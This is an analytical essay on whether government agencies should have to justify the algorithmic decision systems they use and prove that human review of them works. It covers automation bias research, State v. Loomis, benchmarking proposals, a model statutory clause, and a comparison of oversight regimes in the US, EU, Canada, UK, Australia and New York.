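# Requiring government agencies to justify algorithmic systems and prove that human review works

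## Why "a person checks it" became the standard safeguard, and why it is doubted

Human review, in public administration, means that a person checks an individual output of a computer system and has the power to change the result, before or after it takes effect. An algorithmic system is any computer system whose output makes or informs an official decision, such as a simple points score, a statistical model that flags suspicious claims, or a language model that drafts a decision letter. Governments commonly answer worries about error and bias in these systems by saying that the software only advises and that a judge, caseworker or benefits officer decides. Critics ask whether the reviewer can do what this answer assumes, and whether agencies should have to prove it.

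Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is a typical setting. Since 2016, the staff who screen calls about possible child maltreatment there have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The tool uses administrative records to estimate how likely a judge is to order the child's removal from home within two years. For this type of report, state law lets the county investigate or dismiss, so the screener reads the allegation, sees the score and decides. Many American judges receive similar scores about defendants before they set bail or pass sentence.

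### Rules, discretion and the hope of having both

People in these jobs faced conflicting instructions long before they had computers. The political scientist Michael Lipsky, who called them street-level bureaucrats, saw an "essential paradox" in having to treat everyone alike by following set rules while also responding to each person's circumstances. A rule such as "no probation after three convictions" is predictable, but it makes no allowance for a defendant whose convictions are thirty years old. A standard such as "no probation where the public would be at risk" lets a judge consider how old the convictions are, but it also gives the judge discretion that can be used to act on prejudice.

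Algorithmic systems follow rules, applying one formula to every case. This appeals to people who distrust the judgment of individual officials, and some systems predict more accurately than officials do. But they also make errors, sometimes more often for women, minorities and poor people, and they cannot adapt to cases their designers did not foresee. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, traces the popularity of human review to this dilemma. A government that keeps the formula for consistency and adds a person to handle exceptions and mistakes seems to get the benefits of both rules and human judgment. Adding review also costs little, since the official is usually there already.

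### What the policies ask of the reviewer

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that prescribe or recommend human review of public-sector algorithms and sorted them by the principle each one emphasises.

Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. The model is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Twelve of these texts also let a person ask for a human to review an automated decision.

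Fourteen documents stress human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decision-making, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision when the likely impact on people is high. The group also includes Allegheny County's own papers, which assure readers that supervisors "have full discretion over call screening decisions".

The last seven texts call for "meaningful" human input because their drafters saw that a token reviewer would satisfy weaker wording. Washington State, for example, requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact government decisions that involve facial recognition. Green finds three requirements in these texts: the reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, must understand how the system works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely enough to determine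 whether a given arrangement qualifies.

The documents counted are not a representative sample. Green found them by searching recent legislation, academic work and news, and ten of the fourteen texts about discretion concern American risk-assessment tools that he picked because they were controversial. But the general picture has held up, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still calls human oversight "the safeguard every regime relies on".

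### Whether people can do the checking

Green objects to these policies, arguing that people cannot reliably do the checking and that the promise of checking makes poor systems look acceptable and shifts blame for their errors to front-line staff.

The laws about "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to criticize. They do not cover most of the disputed uses, such as bail and child welfare, because a human already makes the final decision in those cases. An agency that is covered can avoid the law by adding someone who clicks "approve". The right to ask for a review afterwards puts the burden on people whom the decision has already hurt, many of whom will not know that the right exists.

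Policies that require discretion or meaningful input demand more of the reviewer, and the argument about them depends on psychology. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output despite contrary evidence. It produces errors of omission, when a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong recommendation.

*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, tested eighty students on a simulated flight task. They watched gauges and a map, and half of them had an automated aid that prompted them when something needed a response. The students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to prompt them for six events, they missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without the aid missed 0.18. The aid also gave six prompts that the gauges or map contradicted,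 and the students followed 3.92 of these on average. Yet over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84. An agency with similar results could truthfully report that it does better with the system and still be wrong to promise that its staff catch the system's mistakes.

Students working a joystick while watching four gauges are in a very different position from a caseworker with a file. Whether the comparison holds probably depends on workload. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, finds complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. That fits a busy hotline better than a judge with time to read. Green, citing the same review, adds that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

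People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes influential experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm err relied more on human judgment than on the algorithm. But it also cites contrary findings, including one line of work in which people agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an "expert system" rather than a human, even after seeing the system make mistakes.

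So there is no fixed level of trust to correct for. Review depends on whether reviewers can tell good outputs from bad ones, and Green reads the research as showing that they mostly cannot. This undercuts the idea, found in some European and British guidance, that a reviewer who routinely agrees with the system is not really reviewing and that regular overrides (departures from the output) are a sign that review is working. If a system gets 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right and a reviewer reverses 100 of the 1,000 at random, about 20 of the reversals will correct an error and about 80 will create one.

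An older argument finds fault with the job itself, not only with the people who do it. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that operators who supervise automatic control in industrial plants have been given "an impossible task". Engineers install the automatic system because it does the work better than the operator, then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working well. The computer takes more factors into account, faster and by more exact criteria, so the operator cannot retrace its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the plant automated the decision because human judgment was not good enough, the operator's sense of what looks acceptable is a poor test.

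She noticed that it gets worse over time for two reasons. Skills fade without use, so the first generation of monitors relies on experience that later generations will never get. Automation also takes away the easy parts of the work, which can make the difficult parts harder. A common remedy is to make operators keep a log so that they pay attention, but she remarked that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Her remark also applies to any agency that has reviewers complete a form.

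Green applies this to government. Agencies adopt a predictive system because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which he considers harder than making their own.

One weakness of the analogy is that a caseworker or judge often knows things the software has no data on, so their review can be useful even if the software predicts better overall. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, models the machine's prediction as depending only on recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. The judge's prediction also depends on facts outside the data, such as expressions of remorse, and on noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. Review can improve on the machine if officials gain more accuracy from the extra facts than they lose to noise. Bainbridge's argument does not show whether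 they do, and there is no reason to expect the same answer in a bail court and a benefits office.

### Comfort and blame

Green's objection about legitimacy would apply even if reviewers were good at their work. Better checking would not fix a system whose purpose is unjust, and would make that system easier to defend. Where the problem is quality, he thinks that calling for frequent overrides amounts to admitting the algorithm can't be trusted without them, and that the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

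Having a human reviewer also lets institutions promote an algorithm's strengths while avoiding responsibility for its faults. Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to inform decisions about help for job seekers. It praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but under criticism described it as a mere "second opinion". In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a false facial-recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the people operating it, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" on national television, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The same chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A more careful detective would not have changed the decision by police leaders and vendors to put it into use.

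These two cases are telling but do not establish a general pattern, and blame can also shift from officials to the algorithm. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithmic recommendation. Recommendations of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, a result consistent with judges feeling less exposed to blame when they could point to the algorithm. This offers little support for human review, because an official who can blame the algorithm may have less reason to check its recommendations.

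### *State v. Loomis*

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the problem of advice that is supposed to help a judge but not decide the sentence. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. He scored as high risk on all three of its scales. The report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. At sentencing, the trial judge said the COMPAS assessment identified Loomis as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, and imposed sentences totaling eleven years,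 six of them in confinement.

Loomis argued that this violated due process. The company that made COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret, so he could not contest how it weighed the facts. The scores described groups of offenders rather than him individually, and they took gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments but set conditions on using the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat them as the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. They must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including that some studies had raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin's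 population.

The court's reasoning relies heavily on discretion. To answer the objection about group data, the court cited the state corrections department's expectation that staff would disagree with the score in about 10% of cases, and said it expected judges to exercise discretion in the same way. But that figure is only a forecast of how often staff will disagree, and the court cited no evidence that they disagree in the right cases. The justices also lacked a firm understanding of the tool. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, recalled that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and had got few answers.

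The court then upheld the sentence on the ground that the score had hardly mattered. The trial judge had given it "little or no weight" and said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. Green sees a contradiction, because the court valued risk scores for giving judges fuller information but approved the use of this one because it changed nothing. A score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to show it to a judge if it isn't allowed to change any.

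One reply to Green is that the court could decide the appeal without a general theory of advice, because Loomis's lawyer had conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. Another is that a factor can count without settling the matter alone. Chief Justice Roggensack drew roughly that line in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. On this reading, a score could tip a close case if other reasons also supported the sentence. But in those cases the score makes the difference between prison and probation, which the court's conditions forbid, and an outsider cannot tell which cases they are. The evidence about Loomis came from the trial judge's own account, but Green points to experiments in which people gave more weight, without noticing, to whatever the algorithm emphasised.

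### Evidence since 2022

Green wrote in 2022 that the "vast majority" of research counted against human review, though he noted an evaluation in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of their tool's errors. Later field results are more mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, who override them often and show no sign of over-reliance, so automation bias may be the wrong worry for courtrooms. However, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, finds that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness, according to the working-paper version. *Better Together?*, by Grimon and Mills (2025), reports a better result from a randomised trial in child protection, where children's hospital admissions for injuries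 fell by 21% when workers who kept full discretion could consult a score.

These findings weaken Green's generalisation more than they weaken his view that agencies should carry the burden of proof, justifying a system and showing evidence for the proposed review before they adopt it. When the same kind of arrangement helps in one office and fails with nine in ten judges in another, an agency cannot rely on evidence from elsewhere.

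## How a duty to justify and substantiate can be built

A legislature that wants each agency to produce its own evidence has to require it, and the requirement has two parts. Under a duty to justify, an agency must give written reasons and evidence that using an algorithmic system is appropriate. Under a duty to substantiate, it must provide evidence that its proposed human review works as claimed. An agency with an accurate risk score could meet the first duty but fail the second if its caseworkers tend to override the score in the wrong cases.

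Anyone drafting such a duty must settle which uses trigger it, who carries the burden of proof, how strong the evidence must be, what alternative the agency must compare the system with (the comparator), who decides, and what happens if the justification fails.

### Green's two stages

Green proposes the fullest model. He wants the main safeguard to be institutional oversight, meaning control over whether and how an agency may use a system, rather than checks on individual outputs.

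In the first stage, the agency writes a report that answers two questions. The first is whether the system belongs in this decision. Some uses fail this test however accurate the system is, and Green counts police facial recognition among them. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the system is. Agencies often skip this question. The Federation of American Scientists, in *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), complains that too many American state leaders consider how to use a system before deciding whether they should.

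The other question is how staff will work with the output. The agency needs evidence that people can oversee this system and that decisions improve when they have it, which proof of the system's accuracy does not provide. Green proposes gathering this evidence in two steps. Developers would first run quick, cheap experiments with lay people to find problems in how people work with the system and to test remedies. Practitioners would then use it under laboratory conditions, with the remedies that worked best. The agency would deploy the system only if the results suggest that it will improve decisions and that staff can oversee it. The report must also include a plan for monitoring the system after deployment, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

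In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and may not use the system until the public or a democratically accountable body, such as a city council, approves it.

Green's default is that human review is "likely to be ineffective, unless proven otherwise", so an agency with no evidence or mixed evidence fails to meet the burden of proof. He bases this default on research that looks less one-sided now than it did in 2022. A better reason for it is that the agency controls the case files, the staff's time and the contract with the vendor, so it can test the review far more easily than anyone else can. Placing the burden of proof on the agency gives it a reason to run those tests.

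### Which uses trigger the duty

A drafter can define the duty's trigger by technology, by a list of uses, or by what is at stake for the person. Technology is the worst option. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, points out that a definition aimed at sophisticated machine learning misses simple tools that governments have used for decades. The algorithms that wrongly took disability benefits from families in Arkansas and wrongly flagged thousands of people in Michigan for unemployment fraud were both crude. A definition broad enough to include them can cover almost everything a modern government does.

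A list of covered uses, such as bail, sentencing and parole, is easier to draft than a test based on the stakes of the decision, but the list will go out of date. Green bases the duty on stakes, though he does not say where the threshold lies. A stakes test applies equally to a spreadsheet and a language model, and it excludes software that books meeting rooms. Someone must rule on borderline cases, so a short list of uses that always count would help.

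Relaxing the duty because a person makes the final decision would be a mistake. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) suggest a similar relaxation of the US requirement that agencies put proposed rules out for public comment. They suggest that the more people remain involved in decisions, the less readily a new system should trigger that requirement. They add that the review must be genuine, with enough time and independence for the reviewer. But this is what the agency has to prove, and an exemption would excuse the agencies that rely most on human review from proving it.

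Systems that choose which cases receive attention also need to trigger the duty to justify and substantiate. An agency that uses software to flag suspicious claims has to set a threshold. Engstrom and Ho assume that reviewers will pay much less attention to the large pool of claims below it. If so, the software has in effect decided those cases alone.

### Who carries the burden

If agencies have no duty to justify their algorithmic systems, the burden of challenging them falls on the people their decisions have hurt. In Arkansas, Medicaid recipients sued after the state replaced nurses' assessments with an algorithm that set how many hours of care disabled people received. Their lawyer obtained the algorithm as a 21-page printout that was extremely hard to scrutinise. The court stopped the state from using the algorithm, but on the ground that the state had failed to notify people of the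 change. In Engstrom and Ho's reading, neither the court nor the litigants had the capacity to examine the tool itself.

Dissatisfaction with this arrangement crosses party lines. In Britain, Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs support the campaign described in Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026). One of them, Victoria Collins, wrote that individuals must not bear the burden of identifying and challenging harmful systems. Sill's *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* (2026), from the libertarian Reason Foundation, calls for clear rules, human oversight and enforceable accountability, both for systems that agencies run and those they buy. A law along these lines would still have to require testing of the human oversight.

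The agency, rather than the vendor, should carry the burden. The vendor knows the software, but it does not know how many files a caseworker handles in a day or how a supervisor treats someone who overrides the software too often. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds a similar gap in European law, whose focus on the companies that provide AI systems does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The agency's contract should oblige the vendor to supply whatever the tests require.

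### What the evidence must show, and how strong it must be

Evidence has to support a definite claim, and "a human is in the loop" is too vague to be one. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes the roles that the person might play. The person may correct the system by catching errors, fitting a general output to a particular situation, or countering bias. They may also keep things going when the system fails, justify the decision, protect the dignity of the person affected, or be accountable. Crootof and colleagues want policymakers to choose among these roles and to regulate the person and the machine as one system, instead of "carelessly placing a human in the loop".

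The role an agency chooses for human review determines what counts as proof that the review works. Error counts can test a claim that reviewers correct mistakes, but they have little bearing on the claim that a family losing its benefits deserves a hearing from a human being. If review is meant to provide that hearing, an agency might show that the conversation takes place and that the official has the time and authority to act on it. The law should hold agencies to the role they name, so that an agency cannot advertise hearings as protection against error when it has proved only that people get them.

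The evidence an agency offers can also vary in strength. Weaker forms include citing published research and comparing offices that happened to adopt a system with offices that did not. To evaluate a system that groups similar cases so that staff can specialise, the US Social Security Administration compared branches that volunteered to use it with branches that refused. Engstrom and Ho object that the volunteer branches may have improved because their managers were more committed.

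Under a proposal called prospective benchmarking, an agency that adopts a system has staff decide a random share of cases without it, then compares their results with those of staff who use it. The Social Security Administration could, for example, switch off Insight, its software for flagging possible problems in disability decisions, for a random set of cases. Because the cases are assigned at random, a difference in results is hard to attribute to anything but the software. The comparison continues after launch, so it can also reveal whether a system gets worse as claimants or circumstances change. An agency can use this method even on a contractor's product whose code it cannot see.

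Having staff decide some cases without the algorithm also guards against the loss of skills that Bainbridge described. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) extends this concern to the people who oversee AI.

The drawback of leaving some cases to unaided staff is that the people in those cases miss out if the system is better. Suppose an agency handles 20,000 cases a year and leaves 1,000 of them to unaided staff. If the system cuts the error rate from 20% to 15%, the agency makes about 50 avoidable errors a year. But if experts determine the right answer in those 1,000 cases and in 1,000 of the assisted ones, the agency can estimate the improvement to within roughly three percentage points.

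Benchmarking has other weaknesses, which Engstrom and Ho acknowledge. Staff who have worked with Insight may learn to look only for what it flags, and then their "unaided" decisions will miss the same problems it does. The suggested remedy is to include people with long experience from before the system, but this is possible only until they retire. Staff who fear for their jobs may try unusually hard on the unaided cases, and staff who like the software may try less hard. Having staff work in teams makes it harder for either group to do this unnoticed.

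Engstrom and Ho would begin measuring when the agency adopts the system, because they doubt that anyone can predict its effects well beforehand, whereas Green would keep it out of use until tests favour it. Laboratory tests miss the pressure of a real caseload, but a live comparison subjects real people to errors in the review process that a short test might have exposed. A law can require a laboratory test before launch and keep approval provisional until a live comparison supports it.

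*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) proposes a softer standard. It was written for two American advocacy groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, after a workshop that included officials and people who receive benefits. The paper agrees with Green that an agency should first ask whether an algorithm is appropriate, and that avoiding unsuitable ones is the most effective way to limit harm. But it would require human involvement in individual decisions whether or not anyone has shown that it works. Agencies would fund that involvement properly, train the reviewers, give current recipients a say in the design, and monitor the results over time. The paper acknowledges that existing research gives no concrete answers about which techniques suit benefits offices, and that nobody is sure what the training should look like. It also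 cites Green for the statement that human oversight improves outcomes and limits bias, which is close to the reverse of his argument. This approach lets an agency start with an untested review process. That may be good enough for routine decisions that staff can easily undo, but it is a poor fit for cuts to home care, where by the paper's own account the harms of algorithmic systems have included preventable deaths.

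### The comparator

Whether human review appears to work can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose staff alone decide 80 of 100 cases correctly, the software alone decides 88 correctly, and staff who review the software's output decide 85 correctly. The combination is more accurate than staff alone but less accurate than the software alone, because the reviewers introduce more errors than they correct.

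The two duties therefore require different comparisons. To justify the system, the agency should compare decisions made by staff using the software with decisions made by staff alone. To substantiate a claim that review corrects errors, it should compare the reviewed decisions with the software's output before review. Benchmarking provides the first comparison automatically, but it provides the second only if the agency records the software's output in every case.

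An agency in this position would have to redesign the review, drop it, or defend it on other grounds, such as dignity. Dropping it can be acceptable. Green himself accepts leaving decisions mainly to an algorithm when the system is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

All this assumes that people agree on what a correct decision is. They usually agree on whether a payment was miscalculated, but much less on whether a pattern of decisions is fair, and a precise-looking figure can hide that disagreement. The agency should have to state which measure it used and who chose it.

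### Who decides, and what follows from failure

An agency that approves its own system knows the work best, but Engstrom and Ho note that agencies have little incentive to look for failures and some incentive to tout successes. They consider an oversight board within the agency, with seats for academics, other agencies and groups such as disability advocates. The board would cost less than formal rulemaking or litigation, but it would take up scarce staff and, without benchmarking, might know too little about how the tool performs. Bunnell (2021) proposes an independent Algorithmic Transparency Commission at state or local level. Green prefers approval by the public or its representatives, which adds legitimacy, though a city council is unlikely to spot flaws in an experiment's design.

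The idea of "institutionalised distrust" can guide how to divide the work. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies earn trust because they build distrust into their institutions, through elections, courts and the division of powers. The same reasoning applies to human review, because reviewers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and so may the auditors who check them. Six principles follow. Overseers must justify their role by showing competence, and auditors should serve limited terms. Groups rather than individuals should make some decisions. No single body should hold all the power, the people affected should be able to appeal, and the public should be able to see how the review works and how well it performs. These principles can conflict. For example, limited terms stop auditors from growing too close to those they audit, but also remove them once they have learned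 the job. Rules based on these principles should assign testing and approval to two separate groups, neither of which includes the people who want the system launched.

An agency that fails before launch can be barred from launching the system. Failure after launch is harder to handle, and Green says less about it. Engstrom and Ho suggest using the courts. Congress could tell judges to defer more to decisions that rest on a properly benchmarked system, or judges could treat decisions without benchmarking as arbitrary. Deference would give agencies a reason to test, but it works only where someone can sue, and American courts mostly stay out of decisions about whom to investigate. Engstrom adds that challenges to individual benefits decisions do little to fix systemic problems. Automatically suspending a system that fails after launch would not require anyone to sue.

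Green also argues that leaders should not be able to blame staff for failing to check a flawed system if the leaders installed it without evidence that staff could do so.

### Objections

The most common complaint is that such requirements burden agencies. Engstrom co-wrote the benchmarking proposal but warns that well-meant procedures can make a government less vigorous, and that wealthy interests exploit accountability measures more readily than poor people do. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, writes that accumulated procedural requirements have made American government harder to understand and less effective.

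A useful test can be small, however. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments (2026)* describes a simulation of the checks that court staff make before a court rules against a defendant who never responded. One group worked unaided and the other used an AI assistant. Each participant reviewed 12 cases, drawn from 168 with known answers, and each group of 17 people produced 204 evaluations. The participants were less experienced than court staff and had up to ten minutes per case, where staff typically spend four, so the results may not carry over to a busy court. The small sample also limits precision. If people get about 80% of such cases right, 204 evaluations per group measure a difference only to within about eight percentage points. A test of this size would detect a review process that fails badly but miss one that is slightly harmful.

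Delay is harder to answer, because Green's steps run one after another and, if the system is good, people suffer from worse decisions in the meantime. Green replies that an agency that turns down an algorithm can still pursue other reforms. That is true, but other reforms also take time. A better reply is to allow a limited trial with random assignment while the full case is pending. Grimon and Mills ran their child-protection study this way, so it produced benefits while it gathered evidence.

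Defenders of algorithmic systems also see a double standard, since agencies rarely evaluate staff who work without them. This is a fair objection to a law that requires a system to be safe in the abstract. It is much weaker against a law that requires the system to be compared with staff working alone, because the agency must then measure the staff too, perhaps for the first time. Algorithmic systems would still face more scrutiny than staff, which is defensible because a faulty formula repeats its mistake across the whole caseload, while officials' mistakes vary, and because an agency can most easily compare the old and new methods when it adopts the system.

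The worry about paperwork is more serious. The economist Broughel (2026) argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that unless agencies' incentives change, AI may give them "better-looking justifications rather than better decisions". A language model can already draft a fluent impact assessment (a written analysis of a system's purpose, benefits and risks) in minutes, and Engstrom notes that such assessments have not yet been shown to be useful. So if the duty mainly requires reasons, agencies will mostly produce paperwork. Broughel proposes making agencies accountable for outcomes. The duty to substantiate can partly do this if it requires results that the agency cannot write for itself, such as error rates from a random sample that outsiders have checked.

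Small agencies may have no one who can run a test, but they can share the work. Engstrom and Ho suggest a common board for federal bodies that decide large numbers of similar claims, and Bunnell's commission could serve the towns and counties of a state. Sharing has limits, however. Green cites evidence that practitioners' responses to an algorithm depend on local details of how an institution introduces it. Counties that buy the same tool could pool the main experiment, and each could then confirm the result with its own staff on a smaller set of cases. A county that cannot run this smaller test has no basis for telling residents that its staff will catch the tool's errors.

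### A model clause

The clause below specifies an option for each of the six choices, in order. The figures are placeholders because Engstrom and Ho do not specify how large the unaided share should be.

> (1) This section applies to any software that makes or informs a decision about a person's liberty, care of children, income, housing or health care, or selects people for investigation, whether or not an official makes the final decision. (2) An agency may not use such software until it has shown that the use is appropriate and that its human review does what the agency claims. If the evidence is missing or inconclusive, the approving body must presume that the review does not work. (3) The agency must state the purpose of the review. If the purpose is to correct errors or bias, the agency must test the review before launch, with its own staff, under ordinary time limits, on cases with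 known answers. For any other purpose, it must supply evidence suited to that purpose. It must publish the methods and all results, and its contracts must allow this. (4) The test must compare reviewed decisions with those of staff alone and with those of the software alone. After launch, staff must decide a random 5% of cases without the software, and the agency must publish both comparisons every year. (5) A body independent of the agency and the vendor must invite public comment and then approve or refuse the use. Approval lasts two years at most. Agencies with similar work may share a test if each confirms the result with its own staff. (6) The agency must suspend the software within 30 days if it misses a publication date, if assisted decisions prove worse than those of staff alone, or if the review does not do what the agency claimed. It must tell the people affected and reconsider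 adverse decisions at their request. It may not discipline a reviewer for missing a kind of error that its own tests showed reviewers usually miss.

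## What current rules require, and what they leave out

Of six prominent regimes, most require an agency to write something down before it uses an algorithmic system, and most call for human review, but none requires the agency to test whether its reviewers catch errors.

The most detailed American rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. It was issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for public agencies do not apply until December 2027. Canada has a Directive on Automated Decision-Making for federal departments, and Australia has a policy on AI in government. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers decisions based on personal data. New York State has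 the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act.

| Regime | Must the agency justify the use? | Against what comparator? | Must it show that human review works? | Who signs off? | What happens on failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (M-25-21) | Yes, for "high-impact" uses | Existing agency processes, in figures or in words | No. Oversight must be "suitable" | An official of the agency, after an internal review | The agency must stop using the AI, unless it has waived the requirement |
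| European Union (AI Act) | No, but it must assess risks to fundamental rights | None | No. The supplier must make effective oversight possible, and the agency must assign competent staff | The agency, which notifies a regulator | The agency must suspend a system that poses a risk, and regulators can order its withdrawal |
| Canada | Partly. It must give reasons for automating | None fixed | No. A person must make the final decision at the higher impact levels | Senior officials, or the Treasury Board for the highest level | The Treasury Board can use its general compliance powers |
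| United Kingdom | Only for its handling of personal data | None | It must be able to show that a person's involvement is "meaningful", but not that it reduces errors | The agency | The regulator can order changes or impose fines |
| Australia | Yes, for uses that need an impact assessment | Alternatives without AI | No | An official of the agency | The policy sets no penalty |
| New York State (as amended in 2025) | No. It must mainly disclose certain tools | None | No | Nobody | The act sets no specific penalty |

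### What the American memorandum demands

M-25-21 replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration but kept many of its safeguards. The strictest apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. M-25-21 lists uses that agencies must presume are high-impact, such as deciding who gets benefits, detecting benefit fraud, screening job applicants and assessing people for bail or parole. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

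The rules do not apply to national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the safeguards for high-impact uses. The definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The rules might therefore not cover a federal program like the crude one that wrongly flagged people for unemployment fraud in Michigan.

Before launching a high-impact use, the agency must test the AI and plan for its risks. If the vendor keeps the code secret, the agency can query the system and study the outputs. The agency must also complete an impact assessment, which is the memorandum's nearest equivalent to a duty to justify. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes", the quality of the data, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and the costs. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system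 must review the assessment and point out gaps. The official who accepts the risk receives those comments and signs.

Existing processes are the right comparison for deciding whether to adopt a system. But the agency may support its case with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so a paragraph predicting shorter queues could be enough. The agency also has to show only an expected benefit. It does not have to keep some cases for unaided staff after launch to find out whether the benefit appeared. The independent reviewer and the person who signs both work for the agency that wants the system.

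The provisions about people are looser still. Agencies must give operators "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" so that they can interpret the output and act on it. Agencies must also ensure human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", but the rules do not define "suitable". "When appropriate", they must give people affected by a decision access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

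A conscientious agency could interpret these words as requiring it to test the people who use a system as well as the software. Vought's memorandum requires testing to "reflect expected real-world outcomes", and the outcome of a fraud score depends on what investigators do with it, so a good test would include the investigators. The "assessment" of operators could mean giving them cases with known answers. But an agency that tests only the software and gives its staff an online course could also argue that it has complied.

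OMB's reporting form makes the lighter reading more likely. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists nine risk management fields that agencies must fill in for each deployed high-impact use. Seven are multiple choice, such as whether the agency has tested the AI and whether an appeal process exists. An eighth offers a list of ways to consult users and the public. The ninth, the only free-text field, is for the system's potential impacts and how the agency identified them. Agencies report whether they have established operator training and whether there is a "fail-safe", but the form has no field for how operators performed in any assessment, who reviews the outputs, or how many errors the reviewers catch.

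An agency can answer every question on this form favourably without knowing whether its human review works. Testing the review would cost money and might produce an embarrassing result, and the agency would get no credit on the form for doing it.

Under the memorandum, an agency must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use of AI that does not meet the requirements. But the chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt out when possible. The memorandum does not set a number of months or cases that counts as "limited". It also creates no rights for the public,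 so a person harmed by a system that should have been discontinued has little basis for suing under it.

OMB's later memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), does not close this gap. It covers contracts for language models and expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Agencies had until March 2026 to give staff a way to report outputs that violate its principles, but staff can report only the violations they notice.

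### What happened at the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI. The technology news site FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done and published the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has most of the government's high-impact uses, filled in all nine fields for the 90 it had deployed, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four other uses or moved them back to pre-deployment. By the government's own standards, this is a success. But Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, was disappointed that the department's 2025 entries gave less detail than the previous year's about how it protected veterans, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased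 by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. She acknowledged that the department might be taking the same care but not publishing it.

Other agencies reduced the number of uses that had to comply. The Department of Energy had two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and reclassified both as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system, and its one remaining deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements. These changes may well be correct. A general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, and an agency should be able to fix a label that was too cautious.

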